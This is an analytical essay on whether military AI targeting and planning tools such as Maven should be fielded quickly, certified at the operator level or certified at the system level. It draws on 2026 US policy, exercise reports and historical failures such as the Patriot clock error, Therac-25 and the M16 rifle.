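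An analyst could pass by rejecting everything if the test had no pass mark for accepting correct recommendations. If she rejects no more than 40 of 1,121 correct recommendations in the test, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that she wrongly rejects fewer than 5 per cent of correct recommendations in general.

### Why the test needs 59 errors

Suppose an analyst misses a share *p* of the tool's errors and her result on one error does not affect the next. Her chance of catching all of *n* errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If she misses 5 per cent in the long run, her chance of catching all of 59 errors is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 per cent. An examiner who sees a perfect score can therefore claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that her miss rate is below 5 per cent. With 58 errors the chance would be just over 5 per cent, so 59 is the minimum. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent at the same confidence,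 she would have to catch all of 299 errors.

Shorter tests are much less informative. An analyst who catches only 80 per cent of errors would still score at least 9 out of 10 on the classroom test more than a third of the time, so that test can only screen out people who have learned very little.

The right standard depends on how much harm a missed error does. Suppose the tool is wrong once in 20 recommendations, so it makes 500 errors in 10,000. An analyst who misses 5 per cent of those errors would let 25 through, while one who misses 1 per cent would let through five. If each missed error could mean a strike on the wrong vehicle, a commander might well want the longer test.

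Demanding a perfect score also fails many good analysts. Someone who misses only 1 per cent of errors has a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59. She has about a one in four chance of passing every test for wrong advice on the way to full authority at the first attempt. Retakes would help her, but also weaker candidates. An analyst who misses 5 per cent of errors would have about a 14 per cent chance of passing the 59-error test at least once in three attempts.

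A longer test that allows one or two misses works better. Examiners get the same assurance from a test with 93 errors and one miss allowed, or from one with 124 errors and two misses allowed. The analyst with a 1 per cent miss rate would pass the first 76 per cent of the time and the second 87 per cent of the time.

### Cost and realism

If errors are rare at work, they should be rare in the test too. When examiners put an error in one of every 20 recommendations, an analyst must review 1,180 recommendations to see 59 errors. At two minutes each, that takes about 39 hours, or a full working week. The test with 299 errors requires 5,980 recommendations and takes about five weeks. More accurate tools need longer tests. If the tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations, the analyst must review 5,900 to see 59 errors.

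Examiners could instead use a four-hour test in which half the recommendations are wrong, but it would only measure whether the candidate can recognise an error when she is looking for one. She would soon expect errors and check every item more carefully than she would at work, so examiners would not learn whether she would still be looking for errors after thirty hours of mostly correct advice.

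One week per person is short compared with an airline pilot's course for a new type of aircraft, but for 1,000 analysts it adds up to about 20 years of working time, and each yearly repeat would take the same again. Specialists would also have to establish what is in the footage and replace test items that candidates had described to their colleagues. If commanders want separate assurance for desert, towns and cloud, each condition needs a separate set of 59 errors.

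A military could spread the test over normal work. Airport security services do something similar with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. At five seeded errors a week, an analyst would meet 59 in 12 weeks and lose little working time. With a targeting tool, however, a fake target that she failed to recognize as fake could lead to a real strike. The software would have to withdraw each fake before she passed it on, and many commanders would probably prefer to keep fakes out of live operations.

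This kind of test is impossible for some tools because nobody knows the right answers. Müller and colleagues discuss AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Nobody can know what would have happened if the leaders had decided differently, so it may be impossible to show that the advice was wrong. An examiner could still check whether an officer asks about the data and considers other explanations, but could not calculate a miss rate.

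### Whether a test predicts performance under stress

A critic can object that passing a test is different from performing in war. An analyst may catch every error in a quiet room, then approve targets without checking them properly on her third night of poor sleep, with missiles landing nearby and a commander demanding an answer. Hay's essay gives this objection some support. He argues that the Army does not yet know how automation bias will affect units under combat stress, and that ordinary academic studies cannot reproduce the fatigue and danger of combat.

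Advocates can reply that the quiet test sets a minimum. Someone who misses errors when rested is unlikely to do better when exhausted, and her commander should want to know that before she handles real targets. Later stages can add pressure. Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres that vary fatigue, stress, pace and how the software presents its advice. He does not propose a certificate, but examiners could use the results to estimate how much worse than her test score a tired analyst is likely to perform.

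This reply is sound but incomplete. An exercise can include only a limited number of seeded errors. If an analyst catches 20 out of 20, the examiner can claim only that her miss rate under those conditions is below about 14 per cent. Exercises also don't put her in real danger of being killed.

To find out whether the scores predict performance in war, a military would have to compare them with the same operators' later errors in operations. The logs that Probasco and colleagues recommend could supply the data, but only after some operators had started using the tool. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still wanted operators to be trained and certified, but they also recommended introducing new tools step by step in exercises and real operations, partly so that experienced users could teach the rest.

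## The case for fielding quickly and training people in use

In 2026 the US president and defence secretary each ordered the armed forces to give their staff AI tools as fast as possible. Supporters of this approach accept that operators need training, but they think people learn a tool best by using it. They think an examination beforehand would take time and teach operators little about the tool's faults.

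### The Pentagon's January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the armed forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven projects to show how fast they can move. One develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes the strike itself. Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Each project had six months to show a first result with its users, and every service and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three more projects.

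Hegseth argues that military AI is a race that speed will decide. Without estimating either risk, he says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system behaves as its users intend.

He also tells officials to "eliminate blockers" in a list of areas that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean holding tests sooner or holding fewer of them. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The training rule in Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, so the board could apparently waive it. The board could also waive an operator examination unless Congress wrote it into law.

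The strategy does not require operators to train before they use a tool. Its instructions on staff mainly concern hiring people with technical skills. Officials will measure how much people use each tool and its effect on their missions, and those figures will largely decide which tools get more money. Nobody has to record how often operators catch a tool's errors. A programme manager whose users spent two months in class would have to report poor usage figures for those months. Hegseth does not rescind any earlier policy by name, but he orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

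### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, also covers the intelligence agencies. Agencies must give their staff the most advanced AI models "without delay" and adapt commercial products to their work. They must also make sure the systems are reliable and controllable, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

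The memorandum contains more safeguards than the strategy, and several have deadlines. The Pentagon had 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. Within 120 days, officials had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and start an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum must teach "relevant personnel" to use AI according to official guidance and to understand its capabilities and limitations. But staff do not have to finish the course before they get an AI tool, and the memorandum does not mention an examination for them.

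Trump also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, and its "associated guidance". Under that guidance, agencies had to set standard training requirements for staff who use AI. The new curriculum may replace those requirements, depending on what the Pentagon and the intelligence chief put in it.

Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from cautious governance to fast adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration becoming more careful than it was in 2025. Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change. The most important point for operators is that,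 under the memorandum, they should get training but can start using a tool first.

### The arguments against waiting

An enemy can improve while staff are still studying for certification. According to Annett and Giordano, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has stressed that the department historically deployed too little AI. The Perry World House memo on battlefield AI gives earlier examples of slow adoption, such as laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, which worked well before the armed forces used them widely. Waiting also leaves staff with their old methods, which produce errors too. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how Maven developed, describes targeting without Maven as a manual process full of inefficiencies and chances for mistakes.

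Certification does not have to take years, though. The test with 59 errors would take each analyst about a week, but preparing it would probably take much longer.

Operators may also need to use a tool in real work to find out where it fails. Teachers can cover only the faults that someone has already found, and new ones appear when the weather, the landscape or the enemy's camouflage changes. A soldier who uses a tool every day may be the first to notice that it misses vehicles on foggy mornings. But she can learn this only if she finds out when she was wrong. A gunner can often learn where a shell landed, but an analyst who reports a truck 500 miles away as a target may never learn whether it carried rockets or water.

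Early use also gives engineers user complaints to work on. If a screen label confuses people, it is better for an engineer to change it than for a thousand operators to learn to work around it. Perry World House describes how Ukrainian developers delivered updates within days to Delta, a system that combines drone, satellite and other sensor data, while units were using it in combat.

It is hard to keep an examination current when the software changes often. If an examiner needs six months to prepare a test for a tool that gets a new version every 90 days, the tool will be two versions ahead by the time the first candidate takes the test. The gap could be wider for the AI models that Hegseth wants in use within 30 days of their public release.

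Finally, staff who cannot get an approved tool may use an unapproved one. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. In September 2024 their government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements and spread phishing messages. Perry World House recommends that commanders offer approved tools for common tasks and train people on the risks of public ones. This risk is a good reason to release a drafting or translation tool quickly, but a weaker reason to release a targeting tool, because a soldier cannot download one that has access to military sensors.

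### How the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven

The best evidence for learning in use comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole targeting process, first in simulations and then with live fire.

The Scarlet Dragon series started in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*). Late that year, software found an inflatable tank in satellite images, and a Marine missile unit hit it. Passing the target to the missile unit took 743 minutes (more than 12 hours). By 2024, after at least ten rounds of experiments, the same step took less than a minute, C4ISRNET reported.

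The exercises grew quickly. The third, in June 2021, doubled the number of units, according to the Potomac Officers Club. Nearly 20 units and platforms took part in the fourth that October, and the Army searched for simulated targets across four eastern states (C4ISRNET, 2021). Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In ‘Scarlet Dragon’* reported that soldiers also tested a direct download of satellite images for the first time. In later rounds the corps connected the system to Space Force operations and brought in NATO members.

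Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of software development, testing, feedback and release, which the corps timed to match its exercises. Engineers from companies such as Palantir worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted which features frustrated them. Some went with the corps on deployments abroad. Managers sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches. The main contractor added and dropped suppliers, and another contractor tested the software continuously.

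Probasco's interviews support the claim that people learn a tool's faults through use. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Some had first dismissed the software as useless. Later, operators switched off particular algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. This is close to calibrated trust, which they seem to have developed through practice rather than an examination.

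There is much less evidence about errors that nobody noticed. A faster handover does not show that the target was right. The corps also had unusual help. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, knew artillery, AI and government contracting, a combination Probasco considers critical to the project's success. Most of Maven's 20,000 users are unlikely to have such an officer in charge or an engineer working beside them.

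### A planning trial at Fort Polk

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie describe a different use of AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute. They served on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade that used AI tools to plan operations at an Army training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

In one session, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the Army's standard format. The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, keep timelines consistent and suggest awkward questions about the plan. They produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage there. Officers still worked out the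 possible plans by hand, and they did not let AI set the commander's intent or authorise fire.

The AI tools got unit names wrong, added control measures that were not in the original order, and reversed phase lines, which commanders draw on a map to coordinate movement. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these mistakes could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a meeting with another unit. The section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to assume the output had already been checked, and the captains credit training and discipline rather than luck.

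The captains draw a cautious lesson from this apparent success for learning in use: "Governance first. Tools second." They want a brigade to set up checking procedures before it adopts AI, with a named person to validate each kind of product. They think a brigade that adopts the tools without these procedures is worse off than one that doesn't use AI. They also want Army schools to teach officers how to check AI output, though they do not ask for an examination.

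The trial is limited evidence. The captains were judging their own staff's work, and they report no comparison with a second staff planning the same operations by hand. They could list only errors that someone caught. The staff could also check a draft against the division's order, but an analyst looking at a blurred vehicle has no such text. The tools also ran on a reliable, unclassified network that an enemy would try to cut.

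### How far the two positions differ

Both camps would let soldiers try an unproven tool in an exercise. Exercises that move from simulation to live fire already train soldiers in stages, much like the supervised stage of a certification scheme. The camps disagree about whether an operator who has practised with a tool but never passed a test may help choose real targets in combat.

Maven's history supports quick fielding less than it first appears to. The corps took about two years to make the system central to its targeting, while Hegseth gave his projects six months to reach a first demonstration. A commander who copied the corps would hold several exercises before relying on a new tool, which most advocates of certification would welcome.

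Exercises and operations overlap. Officials told DefenseScoop (2023) that data from Scarlet Dragon could feed into real operations as they happened. The corps must also be ready to go to war at very short notice. Defense One (2021) describes the exercises as focused on how the Army might use AI if it had to invade somewhere that night. Under a strict certification rule, such a unit might have to leave its best tool behind if half of its analysts had not yet passed. The rule would need an emergency exception, perhaps for operators who work under a qualified colleague.

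An exercise also has a different purpose from an examination. Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, an imagery specialist, told St Clair that he likes Scarlet Dragon because it has no "defined timelines or deliverables" and people can try any idea. That freedom helps them find faults in the software, but the exercise does not show which analyst is ready to forward targets alone. Soldiers might stop experimenting if they could lose their authority for making a mistake.

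The corps could keep the two apart by adding a graded test to the exercises it now holds three times a year. If an analyst spent two minutes on each recommendation and one in 20 contained an error, she would encounter 12 errors in an eight-hour day. She would need five exercises, spread over more than a year, to encounter 59, but she could finish after a single exercise if the corps set aside a full week for the test. The software might have changed by the next exercise, but engineers and operators would be in the same place to work out what she needed to relearn.

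Even with such a test, the two sides would still disagree about who decides when staff are ready. Supporters of quick fielding would leave the decision to the commander, perhaps informed by the test scores. Advocates of certification would let an examiner overrule the commander.

### Cautions from senior officers

Some senior officers have been more cautious than Hegseth. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" at a conference in Tampa in May 2026. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) reports him saying that very few battlefield systems, if any, use "true AI at the edge", meaning on the weapon or device itself. He expects that to change, but also expects the military to keep its current trials and standards for new technology. He argued that a commander must be confident that force will stay within the law of armed conflict,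 because machines "can't be held accountable".

Others in special operations talked mainly about saving time. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the command's top enlisted member, expects AI to take over administrative tasks. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations troops, told Congress that his troops had used AI during the Iran war to turn top-secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, so drone operators could get it sooner. Even a tool like this needs a competent user, since a mistake could expose a source. A Pentagon official, responding anonymously to Bradley's remarks, put more emphasis on finding and striking targets faster.

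Bradley wants "technically fluent" operators who understand their software, but he did not propose an operator examination. He was at least as concerned that weapons strike only where people intend. Training alone cannot ensure that, so he has good reason to want the trials kept. The Barrier Removal Board could waive any trials that rest on department policy rather than statute.

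## The case for certifying the system instead of the operator

Some analysts think operator training comes too late to matter much. By the time an operator first uses a tool, engineers have already chosen its training data and decided how long a person has to object to its advice. If those choices cause most accidents, a government should examine the tool before buying it.

### Faults that begin with the contract

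Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of four US military software systems, gives the theory behind this view. American forces have usually bought software under a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and users test the product near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety to the concept stage.

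Involving users late in a system's design can cause accidents. Screens confuse people because nobody asked what they needed under stress. Engineers miss weaknesses because they do not know how soldiers will use the system, and by the time soldiers report a problem, it may be too late to fix. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, recalls an early interface for the Patriot air-defence system that was so sensitive an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

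Ding compares his theory with two older ones. "Normal accidents" theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems where one fault quickly leads to another. "High reliability" theory holds that a well-run organisation with experienced staff can prevent them.

| | Normal accidents | High reliability | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weakness | The system is too complex, and faults spread too fast | Operators lack the training to manage the software | Developers get too little feedback from users |
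| Timing of the key decisions | During design and later operation | After the system enters service | In the first contract and requirements, often a decade or more earlier |
| Trigger | Parts of the system interact in a way nobody expected | Operators make a mistake and fail to contain it | A predictable problem occurs that nobody has fixed |

If high reliability theory is right, examining operators should prevent many accidents. But Ding expects investigators to find known faults that more training would not have fixed.

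The destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its steering system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. In backup mode, crew at different stations could take over the steering, and they lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists, and when it surveyed ships' crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the *McCain*'s crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, so an operator examination might have helped too. Ding answers that the manuals were so poor that even a good crew could not have managed the system safely.

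Ding also blames design for the *Vincennes* shootdown and for the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. He contrasts these accidents with the work of Kessel Run, an Air Force software team that built its flight-planning tool through repeated trials with users. When the tool struggled during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding's sample is small, with three accidents and one success, all American, and he does not compare them with waterfall systems that worked safely. His cases show that late user involvement can contribute to accidents, but not how often it does.

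### The Patriot clock error of 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery failed to intercept it because of an error in the software's timekeeping.

The Patriot system counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, and the value the Patriot stored was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the system had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

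Technical specialists already knew about the fault and had written a patch. Ding says they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the computer so long without restarting it. The patch reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Ding blames the gap between the Army's users and the contractor, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the failure.

That goes too far, because restarting the computer took about a minute and reset the clock. The Army had warned units a few days earlier that very long running times could upset the tracking, but had not told them how long was too long. If it had told crews to restart every few hours, and they had done so, the error could have stayed small until the patch arrived.

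### A test before the contract

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require a certificate for military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. Robustness here means the system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes, and explainability means people can find out why it gave a particular answer.

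The supplier would record the results on a model card, a standard document that accompanies the system. The card would list gaps in the training data, known failures and the conditions in which testers had shown that the system works. It would also name uses for which the system is not certified. For a vehicle detector, these might include use in towns or in snow.

The group calls the main weaknesses of military AI "upstream design problems, not operator problems". A user may get no warning that conditions no longer match those the model was trained on. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The group says an operator could not detect this as it happened. That is probably true if the operator sees only a ranked list, but an operator with a clear image could still notice that a supposed rocket launcher is a bus.

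An operator also needs time to disagree. The proposal would guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and some defensive systems that must react instantly would be exempt. The rule would not help an analyst who has 30 seconds for each of Maven's recommendations, since a person already approves those strikes.

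The group bases the five-second minimum on research suggesting that people gain almost no useful understanding of a situation in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. The group also says that the difference between manual and automatic control becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, as in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. Five seconds is not enough by that standard. The group says the minimum makes judgment possible but does not guarantee it.

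Ding's theory does not clearly support a test before purchase, because his remedy is to involve users early and repeatedly. If a supplier had to meet a fixed standard before any soldier tried the tool, the Pentagon could end up with another waterfall process. It could avoid this by paying for a small trial with users first and requiring certification before wider use.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

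Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada, killing three. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, uses the case to argue that a person who merely approves a machine's actions is not a safeguard.

The operator sat outside the treatment room and typed the prescription into a terminal. When the machine paused, the screen showed a message such as "Malfunction 54", with no useful explanation, and she could press P to proceed. Dickerson writes that operators restarted the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. The messages rarely meant anything serious, so operators learned to press P. Investigating every pause would have left them time to treat very few patients.

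At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator entered the code for X-rays when she wanted an electron beam. She corrected the mistake within seconds, but the software was still setting up the machine and did not register the change properly. The beam was far too strong. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so she pressed P and gave him a second overdose.

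An examination would not have revealed this fault. The manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible, so an examiner would have had no reason to include one, and might even have marked P as the right answer. The fault appeared only when someone corrected an entry quickly, so a practised operator was more likely to trigger it than a beginner. Stricter training might have taught the operator to stop after an unexplained message, which could have spared the patient the second dose but not the first.

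A better design would have protected patients from both. An earlier model had physical safety devices that could stop such a beam, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The eventual repairs included independent hardware to shut off the beam.

Only a thorough system certification could have caught the problem. The manufacturer's safety analysis in 1983 left out software errors, and US regulators allowed the machine onto the market because it resembled earlier models. At Tyler, the clinic's physicist and the operator found the cause by using the machine, repeating her typing until they could reproduce the message.

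AI tools can also make errors that an operator cannot see. Suppose a targeting tool makes 500 errors in 10,000 recommendations and 100 of them leave no sign on the screen. An analyst who misses 5 per cent of the visible errors lets 120 through. If training cuts her miss rate to 1 per cent, she still lets 104 through. If engineers instead remove half the hidden errors, the total falls to 70 without any change in her skill.

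### Military testing of AI in 2026

A system certificate is only useful if someone can check the supplier's claims, and the Pentagon has lost many of the people who might do that. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational testing office.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian positions at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track purchasing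 route.

Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. GAO did not confirm any such case, and its findings about weapons are not specific to AI.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office removed its annual reports from public view. An official said enemies could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, while critics saw an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

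The Pentagon's responsible-AI team is also small. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

Purchasing practices can make testing harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that suppliers sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not stated a need for it, and that some agencies bought it as a continuing service. The Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms to use for testing and data rights. Without such terms, an examiner might have no right to inspect the training data that a model card describes.

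Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate AI before deploying it. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing staff or facilities. The June memorandum made reliable AI a priority, but Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not name an office to ensure it or direct funds to the work.

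These facts support the claim that testing has fallen behind purchasing, but not that the Pentagon cannot verify any supplier's product. Maven, for example, had a separate contractor that tested its software continuously. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, want the department to reinvest in independent testing and equip testers with newer technology. Both once directed the test office, so they know its work well but also have reason to defend it.

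Ding's complaint about late user involvement still applies. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon bring testers in earlier and get continuing feedback from users. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's policies largely lacked these practices for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending, although the software route had some of them. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five, and rejected one, which GAO says concerned agreements with end users in the Navy.

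### Why a certified system still needs a competent operator

A certificate covers the conditions in which testers tried the system, but a unit may need to use it in others. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven's image-recognition software, which at first had suitable training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. The software was of little use when staff tried to follow refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, and the model needed satellite images of Ukraine. Staff could have learned of this limit from a model card, but only if someone had read it and recognised that Ukraine was outside the tested conditions.

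The group accepts that operators need training as well as a sound system. Owen Daniels of CSET similarly told Military Times that human control depends on a firm understanding of a system's limits, which comes from development, testing and training.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes making operators' readiness part of the system's assessment. Under this proposal, a military would not deploy an AI tool until its users understood its limits and had procedures for using its advice. The tool would also have to meet minimum standards for its data, management, test results and consistency with commanders' intentions. Browne and Bailey concede that complete confidence is impossible and that a system may need thousands of simulated missions, which take time and money. Some faults will therefore reach operators even after careful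 testing.

### Where the two certificates help each other and where they compete

System testers can give examiners the list of failures they need for an operator test. The operator test results can also help engineers, since the screen may be at fault if most candidates miss the same error. Both tests need footage with known contents, so a military could split much of the cost of that footage between them. It would have to keep some footage that neither the engineers nor the candidates had seen.

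Improving the software can also change how operators behave. If a tool makes 500 visible errors and an analyst misses 5 per cent of them, 25 get through. Halving the tool's errors would cut that to about 12, but if the analyst then checked less carefully and missed 10 per cent, 25 would still get through. Someone would have to retest her with the improved tool to find out whether her miss rate had changed.

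The number of users partly determines whether a limited budget is better spent on the operators or the software. Giving all 20,000 Maven users a week-long test would take about 400 years of working time, although many of them do not work on targeting. A correction to the software would reach them all at once. For a team of ten whose supplier no longer maintains the software, training would probably be cheaper than correcting it.

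Time may be harder to share, because examiners need the system testers' findings before they can write a good examination. If system tests took 20 of the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new model, examiners would have ten days to write the examination, train the operators and examine them. A commander who could not extend the deadline should give priority to system tests if the tool's errors are hard to see. If testers have already identified the tool's limits and the unit is moving to unfamiliar terrain, the time would be better spent training and examining the operators.

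## Weapons fielded before their users were prepared: the M16 rifle and the F-104 in West Germany

Advocates of operator certification often cite weapons that troops received too early. Hay writes in a Modern War Institute essay that American soldiers in Vietnam got the M16 rifle with no cleaning kits and little training, and that rifles then jammed in firefights. The West German air force had a similar disaster in the 1960s with the F-104 Starfighter, a fast American jet. In both cases the equipment was also faulty, so certifying the users would have prevented only part of the harm.

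### How the M16 reached Vietnam

Eugene Stoner of the Armalite company designed the rifle in 1957 as the AR-15. It was light and fired a small, fast bullet. After a trial of 1,000 rifles in Vietnam in 1962, the Pentagon's research agency called it outstanding.

According to the US Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), an internal inquiry, the Army at first planned to buy only about 85,000 M16s, mainly for airborne troops and special forces. The United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in March 1965, and in December the Army agreed to equip its fighting battalions there with the rifle. The panel found that this sudden demand left too little time for thorough testing. The Army and other agencies ran about 250 tests of the M16, but only two in a tropical climate. When the Pentagon held a trial in Panama in January 1968, the rifles malfunctioned about once every 296 rounds,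 more than six times as often as in acceptance firing at the factory.

The ammunition had also changed. Early cartridges contained a DuPont powder that the company said it could not mass-produce within the Army's limits for pressure and velocity. In 1964 the Army approved a "ball" powder from Olin Mathieson, which drove the rifle's mechanism harder and made it fire faster. The design limit was 850 rounds a minute, and some rifles later approached 960 in tests. At that speed the bolt mechanism could bounce as it closed, and the next round might not fire.

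Army engineers did not measure the rate of fire when they tested the new ball powder. Colt, the manufacturer, used the older kind of powder in its routine factory tests until about the end of 1966, so those tests did not reveal the problem. But other Colt tests linked ball powder to faster firing and more malfunctions, and in January 1966 the company proposed a new part to slow the rifle's rate of fire.

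The chamber, which holds the cartridge when the rifle fires, was plain steel. It rusted and pitted in Vietnam's humidity, and an empty case could stick in it after a shot. This was the hardest malfunction to clear. A soldier often had to push the case out with a cleaning rod, and many soldiers did not have one.

The first units to receive the M16 had enough ammunition to train with it. After December 1965 the Army gave infantry replacements bound for Vietnam at least eight hours of instruction, but ammunition was short. Infantrymen who transferred from posts outside the United States got no such instruction. The 196th Infantry Brigade received its rifles ten days before it deployed. In autumn 1966 the Army asked its command in Vietnam whether other soldiers also needed the training, and warned that more training would divert rifles and ammunition from the war. The command said the other soldiers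 did not need it.

### What fixed the rifle

In October 1966, after many complaints, the command asked for technical help, and the Army sent a team that spent six weeks teaching units to look after the rifle. The team found too much oil, carbon in the chamber, grit in the magazines and worn parts that nobody had replaced. Manuals, cleaning equipment and spare parts were often missing. The team concluded that poor care was the main cause of the malfunctions.

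The technical remedies came later.

| Problem | Remedy | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers did not know how to care for the rifle | Visiting instructors, leaflets and at least two hours' training for new arrivals | From late 1966 |
| The rifle fired too fast with ball powder | A heavier buffer, the part that cushions the recoil of the bolt | On new rifles from December 1966, but some soldiers still lacked it in early 1968 |
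| Chambers rusted | Chrome plating | Approved in May 1967 and introduced in September |
| Recruits did not train on the M16 | M16 instruction in basic training | Approved in February 1968 |

Soldiers had also written to their parents, who forwarded the letters to Congress, according to an essay excerpted on Bunk, a history website. A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord began an inquiry in May 1967 and visited Vietnam in June. At least half of the men it interviewed there had experienced serious malfunctions, mostly stuck cases. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) followed in October. The subcommittee mainly blamed the ball powder, as did *Defense*, a TIME news report from the same year.

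Test results partly support them. In a large Army study in 1965 and 1966, the M16 had about 11 stoppages per 1,000 rounds, while a nearly identical Colt rifle with the new buffer had three. Both rifles went through the same tests, so a difference in training is unlikely to explain the gap. But stuck cases became rarer in tests after the change of powder, probably because the mechanism pulled harder on the empty case. The US Army panel warned that these figures were not firm, and the Army had a reason to welcome them because it had chosen the powder. Still, the powder may have caused many stoppages without causing most of the stuck cases.

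### How much better training would have helped

A later Army team found that by spring 1967 cleaning and supplies had improved considerably, but many chambers were already pitted. It estimated that a tenth of the M16s in Vietnam would need a new barrel every three months. A Pentagon survey of 1,585 men that August and September found that the rifles had worked steadily better since June, and attributed this to training and discipline. The new buffers might explain some of the improvement, but plated chambers could not, because they had not yet arrived.

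The 1st Cavalry Division is the best comparison. It received its M16s in July and August 1965, before the rush, and in late 1966 it told the Army's team that it was having no trouble with them and wanted instruction only for its repair shop. This good report is more striking because the division's rifles had been in Vietnam longer than most. But the division was reporting on itself, and a commander may not want to admit that his men neglect their rifles.

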